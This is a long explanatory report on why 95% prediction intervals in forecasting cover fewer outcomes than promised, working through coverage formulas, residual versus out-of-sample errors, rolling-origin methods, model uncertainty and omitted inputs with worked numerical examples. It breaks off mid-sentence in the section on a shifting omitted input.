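# Why 95% prediction intervals cover too little when forecast inputs are missing, wrong or shifted

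## What a 95% prediction interval promises

A prediction interval is a range meant to contain a future value with a stated probability. For example, a utility that expects a town to use 500 megawatt-hours of electricity tomorrow might publish a 95% prediction interval of 480 to 520. The single number, 500, is the point forecast. Anyone deciding how much power to buy also needs to know how far off that number might be, so forecasters publish ranges as well as point forecasts. They do the same in economics, weather, medicine and stock control.

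In practice, 95% prediction intervals often contain fewer than 95% of outcomes. Much of this shortfall comes from the model's inputs, the variables it uses to forecast the outcome, such as temperature in a forecast of electricity demand. The model may lack an important input or receive a wrong value for one, or the forecast period may be unlike the period the model was fitted to.

A prediction interval differs from a confidence interval, which is a range for a fixed but unknown quantity such as the town's long-run average demand. Suppose daily demand varies independently around a constant average, with a standard deviation (the typical size of the variation) of 10. After 100 days, the 95% confidence interval for the average extends 1.96 × 10/√100 = 1.96 either side of the estimate. After 10,000 days it extends 0.196, and it keeps shrinking towards zero with more data. A forecast of tomorrow's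 demand has the same error in the estimated average, plus tomorrow's own variation, and the two variances add up to 10² × (1 + 1/n) for n days of data. The prediction interval therefore barely narrows, from 19.7 either side after 100 days to 19.6 after 10,000.

People often confuse confidence intervals with prediction intervals. The Federal Reserve's *Summary of Economic Projections* (2025) puts a "confidence interval" around its median projections of GDP growth, but bases the width on the errors of past forecasts, which makes it a prediction interval as this report uses the term. The confusion can mislead readers. In an experiment described in *How visualizing inferential uncertainty can mislead readers about treatment effects* (2020), people who saw 95% confidence intervals overestimated a treatment's effect, and were willing to pay more for the treatment, compared with people who saw 95%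 prediction intervals. Zhang, Heck and colleagues report in *An illusion of predictability in scientific results* that experts make the mistake too.

### Building the standard interval

Most published intervals come from one recipe. The forecaster makes a point forecast, then estimates the standard deviation of the forecast error, meaning the outcome minus the forecast. Call that estimate s. The limits are:

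lower limit = forecast − 1.96 × s

upper limit = forecast + 1.96 × s

With a forecast of 500 and s = 10, the interval runs from 480.4 to 519.6. Its length, the upper limit minus the lower, is 39.2, and its half-length is 19.6.

The 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, or bell curve, which has 95% of its probability within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. The textbook section *3.5 Prediction intervals* lists multipliers of 1.28 for 80% intervals, 1.64 for 90% and 2.58 for 99%.

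Each value of s applies to one forecast horizon, because errors usually grow as the forecast reaches further ahead. Exponential smoothing, for example, forms each forecast as a weighted average of the latest observation and the previous forecast. *Prediction Intervals* (Chatfield, 1998) gives its error variance h steps ahead as the one-step variance times 1 + (h − 1)a², where a is the weight on the latest observation. With a = 0.3 and h = 12, the multiplier is 1 + 11 × 0.09 = 1.99, so a one-step s of 10 becomes 14.1. A popular shortcut multiplies the variance by h, which would give an s of 34.6. Chatfield warns against this shortcut because it holds only for a random walk, a series in which each value is the previous value plus a new random step.

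The formula assumes that the errors centre on zero, so that the forecast runs neither high nor low on average, that their true standard deviation equals s, and that their distribution is roughly normal. It also assumes that the future will be like the past, because the forecaster can learn the centre, spread and shape only from past data. Chatfield still prefers this simple formula to most of its rivals, but wants forecasters to state the assumptions to whoever uses the forecast.

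### From errors to coverage

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside their prediction intervals. The nominal level is the probability the forecaster attached to those intervals, here 95%, and undercoverage means coverage below that level. A fair check of coverage needs a training period, on which the forecaster fits the model, and a later test period whose outcomes were not used to fit it. Residuals are the differences between outcomes and fitted values in the training period, while out-of-sample errors are the differences between outcomes and forecasts in the test period. A prediction interval has to be wide enough to allow for the out-of-sample errors.

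The 95% applies to each interval separately. A firm that issues twelve monthly sales intervals cannot count on all twelve to contain the actual sales. If the misses were independent, the chance of at least one miss would be 1 − 0.95¹² = 46%.

How far does coverage fall when an assumption fails? Suppose the errors are normal with true mean b and true standard deviation σ, while the forecaster has assumed a mean of zero and a standard deviation of s. The outcome lands inside the interval when the error lies between −1.96s and +1.96s. Subtracting b from the error and dividing by σ turns it into a standard normal variable, one with mean zero and standard deviation one. Doing the same to the two limits gives:

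coverage = Φ((1.96s − b)/σ) − Φ((−1.96s − b)/σ)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at or below z, so Φ(0) is 0.5, Φ(1.96) is 0.975 and Φ(−1.96) is 0.025. If b = 0 and s = σ, the formula gives 0.975 − 0.025 = 0.95, as it should.

Now return to the electricity forecast, with its half-length of 19.6, and break one thing at a time. These numbers are illustrations.

- **Spread somewhat too small.** The true σ is 12.5, so s is 80% of it. The limits sit at 19.6/12.5 = 1.568 true standard deviations, and coverage is Φ(1.568) − Φ(−1.568) = 0.942 − 0.058, about 88%.
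- **Spread far too small.** The true σ is 20, twice the estimate. Coverage is Φ(0.98) − Φ(−0.98) = 0.836 − 0.164, about 67%.
- **Centre in the wrong place.** The spread is right at 10, but demand runs 10 above forecast on average, so b equals one σ. Coverage is Φ(0.96) − Φ(−2.96) = 0.831 − 0.002, about 83%.

The 67% case is plausible, since Chatfield cites neural networks whose out-of-sample errors typically had about twice the standard deviation of their training errors.

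A small error in the interval's centre reduces coverage only slightly. With the right spread, a bias of a quarter of σ leaves coverage at 94.3%, because the interval loses outcomes at one end but gains some back at the other. An s that is 10% too small loses outcomes at both ends, and coverage drops to 92.2%. Larger biases reduce coverage much more, especially if s is also too small. A bias of one σ and an s at 80% of σ give coverage of Φ(0.568) − Φ(−2.568), or 71%.

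With normal errors, coverage depends only on b/σ and s/σ. A problem with the inputs or the period can therefore lower coverage only by moving the centre of the errors away from zero or by making their spread larger than the estimate.

The shape of the error distribution is a third source of wrong coverage, though usually a smaller one at the 95% level. If errors follow a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has much heavier tails than the normal, and are rescaled to have standard deviation s, the standard interval covers 95.7% of them, slightly too much. Exponential errors, which are very lopsided, give 94.8%, though every miss falls on the same side. Heavy tails matter more at higher levels, where a nominal 99% interval covers 97.9% of the same t-distributed errors. Chatfield suggests using 90% or even 80% intervals, partly to avoid the tails, and taking logarithms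 when errors are lopsided. A 95% interval for the logarithm is still a 95% interval after conversion back to the original units.

A forecaster who makes no assumption about the shape of the error distribution can use the Chebyshev inequality, as Gardner did in 1988. It limits how much probability any distribution can place far from its mean. At 1.96 standard deviations it guarantees only 1 − 1/1.96² = 74% coverage. Guaranteeing 95% requires 4.47 standard deviations, which makes the interval more than twice as wide as the standard one, and the guarantee still depends on having the right centre and spread.

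### Coverage on average and coverage in each case

The coverage discussed so far is marginal coverage, an average over all forecasts. Conditional coverage is coverage within cases that share some feature, such as hot days or young patients. Intervals can have 95% marginal coverage but cover much less in some of these groups. Suppose the utility's intervals cover demand on 98% of ordinary days but only 68% of very hot days, and one day in ten is very hot. Marginal coverage is 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 68% = 95%, yet the intervals miss demand on 32% of very hot days, when the grid is under strain.

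Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, put the problem in terms of a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The doctor's ranges could be right for 95% of all patients and for none of those under 25, provided older patients make up the difference. In symbols, if X stands for the inputs, Y for the outcome and C(X) for the interval, marginal coverage at 95% requires

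P(Y lies in C(X)) ≥ 0.95

while conditional coverage requires

P(Y lies in C(X), given X = x) ≥ 0.95 for almost every x.

Patients would prefer the conditional version, but no method can guarantee it without assumptions about the distribution of the data. Methods such as conformal prediction can guarantee marginal coverage when the new case comes from the same distribution as the old ones. Conformal prediction sets interval limits from a model's ranked errors on data held back from fitting. But Barber and colleagues restate an earlier proof that any method that guarantees conditional coverage without assumptions about the distribution must produce intervals of infinite expected length at almost every value of a continuous input. This is because no finite sample can rule out a sudden jump in the outcome's behaviour at one particular value of that input.

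They then considered a weaker requirement, 95% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of the population. One crude way to meet it is to issue 99.5% intervals to everybody. At most 0.5% of all cases are then missed, so even if every miss fell in one such subgroup, its miss rate would be at most 0.5%/10% = 5%. With normal errors, this raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.81 and makes the intervals 43% longer. Their main theorem shows that, without further assumptions, no method can do substantially better. Intervals can be shorter when the forecaster specifies in advance which groups need the guarantee.

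An interval's length matters as well as its coverage, because an extremely long interval can cover nearly every outcome. Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues (2004), in *Verifying probabilistic forecasts*, call a method calibrated if events it gives probability p happen with frequency p. For intervals, this means that coverage matches the nominal level. Of two calibrated methods, the one with shorter intervals is more useful.

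Calibrated methods can produce prediction intervals of different lengths. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) compares two imaginary weather forecasters. Each day's outcome is normal with standard deviation 1 around that day's mean, and the daily means follow a standard normal distribution. The "ideal" forecaster knows each day's mean. The "climatological" forecaster ignores it and issues the long-run distribution every day, with variance 1 + 1 = 2. Both forecasters' 95% intervals cover 95% of outcomes over the long run, but the ideal forecaster's have length 2 × 1.96 = 3.92 and the climatological forecaster's 2 × 1.96 × √2 = 5.54.

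The coverage formula shows how coverage on a single day can differ from average coverage. On a day whose mean is 2, the climatological forecaster has b = 2, σ = 1 and s = √2, and coverage is Φ(0.77) − Φ(−4.77), or 78%. On a day whose mean is 0, it is 99.4%. The missing input counts as an error in the interval's centre on any single day and as extra spread over the whole record. The forecaster still achieves 95% coverage on average because the intervals are wide enough to allow for that extra spread.

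### Why intervals come out too narrow

Forecasters who leave out that allowance get undercoverage, and Chatfield reports that more than 5% of outcomes typically fall outside 95% intervals. The chapter gives five possible reasons, not all of which need apply at once:

1. The errors may not be normal. They may be lopsided or heavy-tailed, and mistakes in the data may distort them further.
2. A model with several variables may need forecasts of its own inputs.
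3. The analyst may have chosen the wrong model.
4. Even with the right model, the analyst has to estimate its parameters.
5. The underlying model may change, either during the period of fit or afterwards.

Having to forecast inputs can cause problems even when the model is sound. A demand model may work well in training, where it uses known temperatures, but then have to run on a weather forecast.

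Mistakes in the data can also make inputs wrong, and omitting an input is one way of choosing a wrong model. Chatfield describes a study by the statistician David Draper that shows how much the choice of model can matter. Ten econometric models forecast the 1990 oil price from data up to 1980, and none of their intervals contained the actual price. Draper attributed only about 20% of the total predictive variance to uncertainty about the future given the selected model, which is normally the only part an analyst counts. As a rough illustration, if s² is 20% of σ², then s is 45% of σ, and the formula gives 62% coverage even with no bias.

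Estimating parameters reduces coverage much less, unless the series is short. In the simple case of a constant mean and known σ, estimating the mean from 50 observations multiplies the forecast error's standard deviation by √(1 + 1/50), an increase of about 1%. Ignoring that increase lowers coverage from 95% to 94.8%. Chatfield considers the effect minor compared with uncertainty about the model itself, though it can matter with fewer than about 50 observations, especially when a model has many parameters.

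The list has no separate entry for input shift, in which the inputs move to values that were rare in training while their relationship to the outcome stays the same. A demand model fitted to mild summers can fail in a hot one even though people still use their air conditioners the same way at any given temperature. A regime change, by contrast, is a change in the underlying model. Chatfield gives the 1973 oil crisis and the 1990 Gulf war as examples of events that suddenly caused one, and concludes that no method of computing intervals is likely to succeed after such a sudden change.

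## Setting the width from errors on new data

A 95% interval can cover far fewer than 95% of outcomes even when every input is present and correct. This happens largely because forecasters estimate s, the standard deviation of the forecast error, from residuals, which are usually smaller than errors on new data. Forecasters need to know the size of this shortfall before they can tell how much a bad input reduces coverage.

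### Why residuals understate future errors

Fitting a model means choosing the parameters that make its residuals small. Part of the fit is to chance variation in the training data, which will not repeat itself. For a linear regression with p coefficients, n observations and true error variance σ², the average effect is:

mean squared residual = σ² × (1 − p/n)

mean squared error on new outcomes = σ² × (1 + p/n)

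The second line applies to new outcomes at the same input values as the training data. With 50 observations and 10 coefficients, the two lines equal 0.8σ² and 1.2σ². If s is calculated from the residuals without adjustment, it is √(0.8/1.2) = 82% of the standard deviation of the new errors, and by the coverage formula a nominal 95% interval covers about 89%. With 500 observations and the same 10 coefficients, the interval covers 94.5%.

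Regression has standard corrections for both lines. Dividing the sum of squared residuals by n − p instead of n gives an estimate of σ² that is right on average, which in the example raises coverage to 93%. The rest of the gap comes from uncertainty about the coefficients, and the forecaster has to add that to the forecast variance. With a single input x, the formula is:

forecast error variance = σ² × [1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)²/Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²]

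Here x₀ is the input's value for the new forecast, x̄ is its average in the training data, and the sum is over the training observations. The 1 + 1/n is the same factor as for a forecast around a constant average. The last term adds the error in the estimated slope, which matters more the further x₀ is from x̄.

Suppose a utility fits demand to temperature on 50 days that averaged 20 degrees with a standard deviation of 5, so that the sum is 50 × 25 = 1,250. For a 20-degree day the bracket equals 1.02. For a 35-degree day it equals 1 + 0.02 + 225/1,250 = 1.20, and the interval should be about 10% longer. With 500 such days the sum is 12,500, and even the 35-degree bracket is only 1.02. More observations increase both n and the sum, so the two correction terms shrink roughly in proportion to 1/n, while the leading 1 stays where it is. (A strict calculation also replaces 1.96 with a slightly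 larger multiplier from the t distribution, 2.01 for 50 days, because σ is itself an estimate.)

The correction for parameters can still be large in distant forecasts. In *Prediction intervals too narrow*, a post on R-bloggers, the statistician Rob Hyndman gives the example of a random walk with drift, which also moves by a constant amount at every step. With fifty observations, the constant is estimated from 49 changes, and any error in it enters the forecast again at every step. The error variance h steps ahead is therefore hσ² × (1 + h/49). The correction widens the interval by 1% one step ahead and by 35% forty steps ahead, the horizon Hyndman uses. Leaving it out at that horizon reduces coverage from 95% to 85%. Hyndman's own forecasting software had one function that included the correction for this model and another that did not.

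Choosing the model on the same data shrinks the residuals again. The n − p correction counts only the coefficients the analyst kept, not the inputs, transformations and alternative models the analyst tried and dropped. Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, describes a simulation in which Adams applied 114 regression strategies to artificial data whose outcome was unrelated to any of the inputs. The p-value of the fit, meaning the chance of a fit at least that good when no relationship exists, should have averaged 0.5. Under every strategy that used one of two common procedures for selecting inputs, it averaged less than 0.01. An analyst following one of these strategies would have seen strong evidence of a relationship that did not exist, and residuals that were too small.

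The selected model may also be wrong. In *How poorly does my forecast perform under a wrong ARIMA model?*, González Sopeña, Dasgupta and colleagues split the mean squared forecast error into an unavoidable part, a part due to estimating parameters, a part due to using the wrong model, and a cross-term that fades in large samples. As the sample grows, the parameter part goes to zero but the model part does not. Wrong models are also common in short series. The paper cites an earlier test of a method for selecting ARMA models, which forecast a series from its own past values and past errors. For one ARMA process, the method picked the right number of terms in only 34% of samples of 50 observations.

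A wrong model can still give a good interval one step ahead, because its misfit makes the residuals, and so s, larger. The interval tends to be worse further ahead, where the forecaster relies on the model's formula to calculate how much errors grow.

### Coverage in models with no outside inputs

The combined loss of coverage can be large. In the M-competition, published in 1982, forecasters applied many methods to 1,001 economic, business and demographic series. Makridakis, Hibon, Lusk and Belhadjali tested intervals on those series in *Confidence intervals. An empirical investigation of the series in the M-competition* (1987). During fitting, the share of observations outside the intervals was close to the theoretical figure. During forecasting, it was much higher for the great majority of series, horizons and methods.

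The R-bloggers post reports that nominal 95% intervals from exponential smoothing models covered between 71% and 87% of held-out observations. The figures come from *A state space framework for automatic forecasting using exponential smoothing methods* (Hyndman, Koehler and colleagues, 2000), which used series from the M-competition and the later M3-competition. If the errors were normal and centred on zero, their true standard deviation was about 1.3 times the estimate at 87% coverage and about 1.9 times at 71%.

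Exponential smoothing forecasts a series from its own history alone, so errors in outside inputs such as temperature or price could not have caused the low coverage here. A forecaster who sees 80% coverage from a model with outside inputs therefore cannot assume that input errors caused the shortfall. However, these were real series, and some of them probably changed their behaviour after the models were fitted, so the 71% to 87% coverage probably reflects some regime change as well as the losses described above.

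A simulation can separate the two because its designer controls how the data arise. Ellis ran one in *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (2016), on freerangestats.info. It used 10,000 series of 100 observations each, all from the same ARIMA(1,1,1) process. The three numbers mean that the process uses one past value, one round of differencing (modelling changes instead of levels) and one past error. Ellis fitted models to the first 90 observations of each series and forecast the last 10.

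When Ellis supplied the correct orders and estimated only the coefficients, coverage was just below the nominal 80% and 95%. When the software also chose the orders, coverage was noticeably lower, and it fell further as the horizon lengthened. Ellis suspects that the choice of differencing caused most of the drop, because it determines whether the modelled series returns to a stable level or wanders without limit. The process did not change between fitting and forecasting, and the software searched within the right family of models, so automatic selection probably reduces coverage by at least this much on real data.

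### The oil price forecasts of 1980

In Chatfield's version of the oil-price example, all ten models' intervals missed the actual price. His version differs somewhat from the account in Draper's own paper, and the differences affect how strong the example is as evidence.

In 1980 the Energy Modeling Forum, a working group at Stanford University, ran ten econometric models under twelve scenarios. Each scenario was a set of assumptions about the models' inputs, such as oil supply and economic growth. The group emphasized one "reference" scenario. Draper works through the forecasts for 1986. Under the reference scenario, the ten models' forecasts of that year's oil price averaged about $39 a barrel, and the spread between them implied a 90% range of $27 to $51. The actual price was about $13. By then, governments and companies had invested an estimated $500 billion based on forecasts like these.

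The group never published an interval for any single model, so the range reflected only the disagreement between models under one scenario. Draper rebuilt the forecast to include the rest. This meant giving each scenario a probability, weighting the models equally, and assuming that each model's forecast had a standard deviation equal to 25% of its value. The resulting variance of 895 breaks down as follows:

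| Source of uncertainty | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Which scenario would occur | 354 | 40% |
| Which model was right, given the scenario | 363 | 40% |
| The outcome, given both model and scenario | 178 | 20% |

The 20% that Chatfield quotes depends heavily on the assumed 25%. Draper tried values from 5% to 30%, and since the variance is proportional to the square of this number, the share would run from about 1% to about 26%. It stays small throughout, which matters more than the exact figure. The 40% for scenarios is uncertainty about inputs, so only the second row is model uncertainty in the sense used here.

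The actual 1986 price of $13 was below even the rebuilt forecast's 1st percentile, which was $14. The 5th and 95th percentiles were $20 and $92. Draper argues that $13 was at least conceivable under this distribution, unlike under a range of $27 to $51, and that planners who had seen the distribution would have hedged more. That seems fair, but making $13 conceivable required a 90% interval $72 wide.

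### Collecting errors from a rolling origin

Adding up every source of uncertainty by theory is hard, and in Draper's case it required guesses. The alternative is to make forecasts at many past dates, using only what was known at each date, and measure their errors. Forecasters call this rolling-origin evaluation because the date a forecast starts from is its origin. In 1971, Williams and Goodman proposed setting interval widths from these errors and tried it on monthly counts of business telephone lines. Chatfield reports that the results were promising but that few people adopted the method, presumably because computers of the time were too slow.

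Lee and Scholtes (2013), in *Empirical prediction intervals revisited*, give a modern version. For forecasts h steps ahead:

1. Choose a window length w, and fit the model to the first w observations.
2. Forecast the value h steps after the window ends, and record the outcome minus the forecast.
3. Move the window forward by one observation, dropping the oldest. Refit the model and record the next error.
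4. Continue until the data run out. A series of n observations gives n − h − w + 1 errors.
5. Forecast the real future from the latest w observations. Add the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the recorded errors to that forecast to get the limits.

If the errors look normally distributed, the forecaster can instead use their mean and standard deviation in step 5, setting the limits at forecast + mean error ± 1.96 standard deviations. Including the mean error shifts the interval to correct for a forecast that is consistently too high or too low. The forecaster should also repeat any automatic model selection inside each window. Otherwise the selection will have used outcomes that are supposed to be new.

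The window has a fixed length because, if it grew over time, early errors would come from models fitted to less data than later ones, and the collection would not describe the errors of any one forecast. A longer window gives better forecasts but leaves fewer errors from which to set the interval's width. With 120 observations, Lee and Scholtes found that windows of 20 to 30 worked reasonably well.

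They compared this method with the usual model formula on simulated series of 120 observations, using windows of 30. The results below use normal limits and a nominal level of 80%. In an AR(1) series, each value is a fixed fraction of the previous one, here 0.85, plus a random step.

| True series | Model used | Steps ahead | Coverage, model formula | Coverage, rolling errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
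| AR(1) | AR(1) | 1 | 79% | 79% |
| AR(1) | AR(1) | 10 | 74% | 74% |
| Random walk | AR(1) | 1 | 78% | 79% |
| Random walk | AR(1) | 10 | 67% | 73% |
| AR(1) | Random walk | 1 | 80% | 80% |
| AR(1) | Random walk | 10 | 92% | 77% |
| AR(1) | AR(1) plus a constant bias | 1 | 59% | 79% |
| AR(1) | AR(1) plus a constant bias | 10 | 69% | 75% |

Using rolling errors did not help when the model was right, but usually did when it was wrong. It helped most when the forecast had a constant bias, which in this test equalled one standard deviation of the random step. For that bias, the coverage formula predicts 60% coverage at the 80% level, close to the 59% in the table. A wrong model can also make intervals too wide, as the random-walk model did, because its formula lets errors grow without limit while the true series keeps returning to its average.

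The method did not reach 80% coverage at ten steps in any of these cases. A series of 120 observations yields only 81 ten-step errors, and neighbouring errors overlap in time, so they carry less information than 81 independent ones. Percentiles are even harder to estimate. For a 95% interval from 90 one-step errors, Lee and Scholtes's rule uses the third smallest and third largest errors as the limits. Even if the errors were independent, a new one would fall between them only 85/91 = 93.4% of the time.

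Their guarantee of correct coverage in large samples also requires the series to behave the same way throughout, and it applies only to marginal coverage. For a model with outside inputs, the errors include input failures only if the rolling forecasts use the values that were available at each origin. If the same forecasts are rerun with the recorded values, any shortfall below 95% coverage is the part of the loss that forecasting the inputs did not cause.

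### When residuals do better

Residuals can be a better guide than errors on new data. *Probabilistic forecasting via post-processing prediction errors* (Zaborowski, Lipiecki and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 14,407 monthly series from the M4 competition, a later contest with 100,000 series. It combined three standard forecasting models with four methods of turning past errors into a forecast distribution, and ran each combination once with residuals and once with errors on new data. Residuals gave the better score in eleven of the twelve combinations.

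They did not use the residuals raw, however. They first applied each method to the residuals to get a set of quantiles (values that the outcome has a stated probability of falling below), and then stretched those quantiles around their median:

new quantile = median + (old quantile − median) × (model's standard deviation at horizon h / standard deviation of the residuals)

Suppose the residuals have a standard deviation of 10 and their 97.5% quantile lies 22 above the median. If the model's formula gives a standard deviation of 14.1 twelve months ahead, the rescaled quantile lies 22 × 1.41 = 31 above the median. This method takes the distribution's shape, including any skew, from the residuals and its width from the model's formula. The formula corrects for the number of fitted parameters, so rescaling partly corrects for the residuals being too small. Rescaling doesn't account for uncertainty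 about the choice of model, because the formula comes from the chosen model.

The out-of-sample versions also differed somewhat from the rolling method described above. Zaborowski and colleagues collected only one-step errors and used the model's formula to extend them to longer horizons, so the test does not show how errors collected directly at twelve months would have performed. They also let the training window grow, starting from 72 observations. Many of their out-of-sample errors therefore came from models fitted to much less data than the final one, a practice Lee and Scholtes warn against. The out-of-sample versions also had 72 fewer errors, a limitation that Zaborowski and colleagues acknowledge.

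Their measure was the continuous ranked probability score, which compares the whole forecast distribution with the outcome. They approximated it by averaging a penalty over 99 quantiles, from 1% to 99%. Only four of those quantiles lie outside a 95% interval, so a method could improve its score by getting the middle of the distribution right and still have 95% intervals that are too narrow. The paper does not report coverage. The differences in score were also small. All the versions beat the standard normal distribution, by up to 4.6%, and the advantage of residuals in the eleven combinations ranged from 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points.

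The result is still useful to anyone with long series and simple models. Each series had at least 27 years of monthly data, and tuning a few parameters on that much data hardly shrinks the residuals. Generating the out-of-sample forecasts took about 200 times as much computing. For one model, that meant over three minutes per series instead of about one second. A firm that has kept its old forecasts has already done this computing. The case for using residuals is much weaker for a model that has many parameters or that an analyst found after a long search, and the neural networks in Chatfield's chapter are a good reason to be careful.

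A forecaster can also keep the model's formula and use new data only to correct the width. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2019), in *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition*, started from a formula that allows for parameter uncertainty, then added a margin that shrinks as the series gets longer. They set the margin by withholding the last part of the training data and looking for a value that gave good coverage without making the intervals needlessly long. On the M4 series, the coverage of their 95% intervals was within about half a percentage point of 95% overall, and within one point for every type of series from hourly to yearly. This was a less demanding test than forecasting in advance, because they developed the intervals after the competition ended, and the result is an average over many series. But it shows that undercoverage of the size Hyndman found can be avoided when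 the inputs are not the problem.

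## When an input is left out of the model

Leaving an important input out of a model usually makes its prediction intervals wider and keeps their marginal coverage close to 95%. Coverage falls when the missing input behaves differently in the forecast period than in training, which can happen even when every input in the model looks normal.

### How the interval allows for a missing input

Suppose the true relationship is

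y = βx + γz + ε

where y is the outcome, x is an input in the model, z is an omitted input and ε is random noise. In the electricity example, x could be temperature and z could be activity at a large factory. The forecaster fits y to x alone. If z is unrelated to x, the fitted slope is still close to β, and the average effect of z becomes part of the intercept. The rest of z's effect ends up in the residuals, whose variance is

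s² = γ² × Var(z) + Var(ε)

The forecaster calculates the interval's width from s, so the interval allows for the variation in z even if the forecaster doesn't know the factory exists.

Suppose γ = 1 and x, z and ε are independent normal variables with variance 1. A model with both inputs has s = 1 and a half-length of 1.96. Without z, s is √(1 + 1) = 1.41 and the half-length is 2.77. If one unit is 10 megawatt-hours, leaving out z widens the utility's interval from 19.6 to 27.7 megawatt-hours either side of the forecast. Both intervals cover 95% of outcomes, because the errors centre on zero and s equals their true standard deviation.

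The climatological weather forecaster from the first section is in the same position as this utility. When Gneiting and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes, that forecaster's 90% intervals covered 90.7% of them.

The result also holds when many inputs are missing. *Conditional predictive inference post model selection* (Leeb, 2009) considers an outcome that depends on any number of inputs, even infinitely many, where the inputs and the noise are jointly normal. Whichever inputs the analyst keeps, the outcome is a linear function of them plus normal noise of constant variance. The model with missing inputs is therefore a correct model of a noisier relationship. Its intervals cover as well as those of a complete model with the same number of coefficients and observations, however much the missing inputs matter. Leeb's proof requires normality and new cases from the same distribution as the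 training data, though Leeb cites simulations suggesting that normality is not essential.

### When the error variance cannot adjust

All of this requires the forecaster to estimate the error variance from data. In *Position*, Melev and Kauermann (2025) ran simulations in which they gave the model the true noise variance, 4, instead of having it estimate one. They used Bayesian regression, which starts with a prior distribution for each coefficient, describing which values are plausible before seeing the data, and then updates it. The model had 20 coefficients and only 30 observations to fit them. The true coefficients came from a standard normal distribution, while the 21 priors they tried had centres from −10 to 10. The nominal level was 90%, and they averaged the results over ten runs.

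They also tested recalibrating the intervals. Using another 30 observations, they moved the limits of every interval further into the tails of its forecast distribution until at least 90% of the outcomes were inside.

In one set of simulations, the outcome also depended on a variable missing from the model. When that variable's coefficient was 1, the original intervals covered too little, and recalibration restored 90% coverage. When it was 3, both sets of intervals fell short of 90%, but the recalibrated ones came closer.

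The design mixes the omission with several other problems, including the fixed variance, so it doesn't establish that recalibration fails when the missing variable is important enough. If the missing variable is standard normal like the others, it adds the square of its coefficient to the error variance, and the model's intervals don't account for this increase. The table shows the effect on a 90% interval, assuming the model's other coefficients are correct.

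| Missing coefficient | True error variance | Coverage with variance fixed at 4 | Half-length used | Half-length needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 90% | 3.29 | 3.29 |
| 1 | 4 + 1 = 5 | 86% | 3.29 | 3.68 |
| 3 | 4 + 9 = 13 | 64% | 3.29 | 5.93 |

A model that estimated the variance would have used roughly the half-lengths in the last column.

The priors also caused undercoverage on their own. Melev and Kauermann ran the same simulations with no variable missing, and coverage still fell to about 50% when the prior's centre was far from zero. Thirty observations are too few to correct a prior that puts 20 coefficients near 10 when they are really near 0. Recalibration restored 90% coverage only for priors centred between −5 and 5. Even with the prior centred at zero, the original intervals covered less than 90%. In theory they should cover slightly more than that on average, because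 that prior allows for more variation in the coefficients than the simulation produced. The shortfall is probably due to chance over ten runs or to numerical approximation.

Melev and Kauermann name numerical limits as a major reason for the failure with a coefficient of 3. Their software represented each forecast distribution by a finite number of random draws, and recalibration cannot move an interval's endpoint beyond the most extreme draw. Omitting the input should not, by itself, have required an endpoint that extreme. A half-length of 5.93 is 2.97 times the model's fixed standard deviation of 2, which leaves a probability of 0.15% in each tail, so a few thousand draws would reach it. The paper mentions cases that need tail probabilities of around 10⁻⁴⁰, and these must also involve a badly placed prior.

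In principle, recalibration works even when the model is poor, provided the extra observations come from the same process as the future ones. With only 30 extra observations it is imprecise, because limits just wide enough to cover 27 of them cover a new outcome 27/31 = 87% of the time on average. These simulations are stronger evidence against fixing the error variance in advance than against recalibrating a model with a missing input.

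### Coverage at different values of the missing input

In the illustration with γ = 1, as with the climatological forecaster, coverage is about 99% on days when z = 0 but only 78% on days when z = 2.

The contrast is sharper when the missing input is a rare event. Suppose that on one day in 20, at random, a steelworks runs a furnace that adds 6 units to demand, and the noise still has variance 1. Without this input, the error variance is 36 × 0.05 × 0.95 + 1 = 2.71 and the interval's half-length is 3.23. The forecast is on average 0.3 too high on ordinary days, when coverage is 99.8%, and 5.7 too low on furnace days, when coverage is 0.7%. Marginal coverage is 0.95 × 99.8% + 0.05 × 0.7% = 94.8%. The utility could therefore audit its record and find nothing wrong with the coverage, although the intervals miss demand on almost every furnace day.

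Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, derive the general version of this trade-off. For any given x, the variance of the outcome in a model without z is:

Var(y given x) = average of Var(y given x and z) + average of bias²

Both averages are over the values z can take at that x. The bias is how far off the forecast is at each value of z because the model omits z. The formula holds without normality or a linear relationship. With γ = 1, it gives 1 + 1 = 2, as before.

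Gruber and colleagues also point out that coverage can vary with z even when the bias is always zero, because z may affect only how noisy the outcome is. Suppose the noise has standard deviation 1 on half of all days and 2 on the other half, depending on z. The average variance is 2.5, so the interval's half-length is 3.10. Coverage is 99.8% on quiet days and 88% on noisy ones, or 94% overall. Because z doesn't improve the point forecast here, a method that chooses inputs by point-forecast accuracy would leave it out even if the data included it.

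### Why a flexible model does not help

Gruber and colleagues reject the view that forecasters with a flexible enough model can safely ignore the uncertainty from having the wrong model, because it assumes that the data contain all the relevant inputs, measured without error. Some machine learning researchers hold this view because a neural network or other flexible model can learn almost any relationship between its inputs and the outcome.

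A model that uses only temperature must make the same forecast for two days with the same temperature, even if factory activity differs. Its best forecast is the average demand at that temperature. In the illustration, this leaves an error variance of 2, no matter how flexible the model is or how much data it has. The interval's half-length stays at 2.77 until someone records z.

A flexible model can still use any information x contains about z. If the factory runs mainly in mild weather, the model can learn a bump in demand at mild temperatures and produce shorter intervals. But the bump is useful only while the factory continues to run mainly in mild weather.

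Whether noise is unavoidable therefore depends on the data. Many methods divide uncertainty into aleatoric, which is irreducible randomness, and epistemic, which more knowledge could remove. Gruber and colleagues note that the squared bias from a missing input looks aleatoric to anyone who has only x, and epistemic to anyone who could also collect z. A model's estimate of "irreducible" uncertainty should not discourage a forecaster from looking for better inputs.

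### When the missing input's average changes

The intervals cover 95% because the training errors included the usual variation in z. If the factory expands and the mean of z rises by 2 in the test period, errors that used to centre on zero now centre on 2. Their standard deviation is still 1.41, and coverage is:

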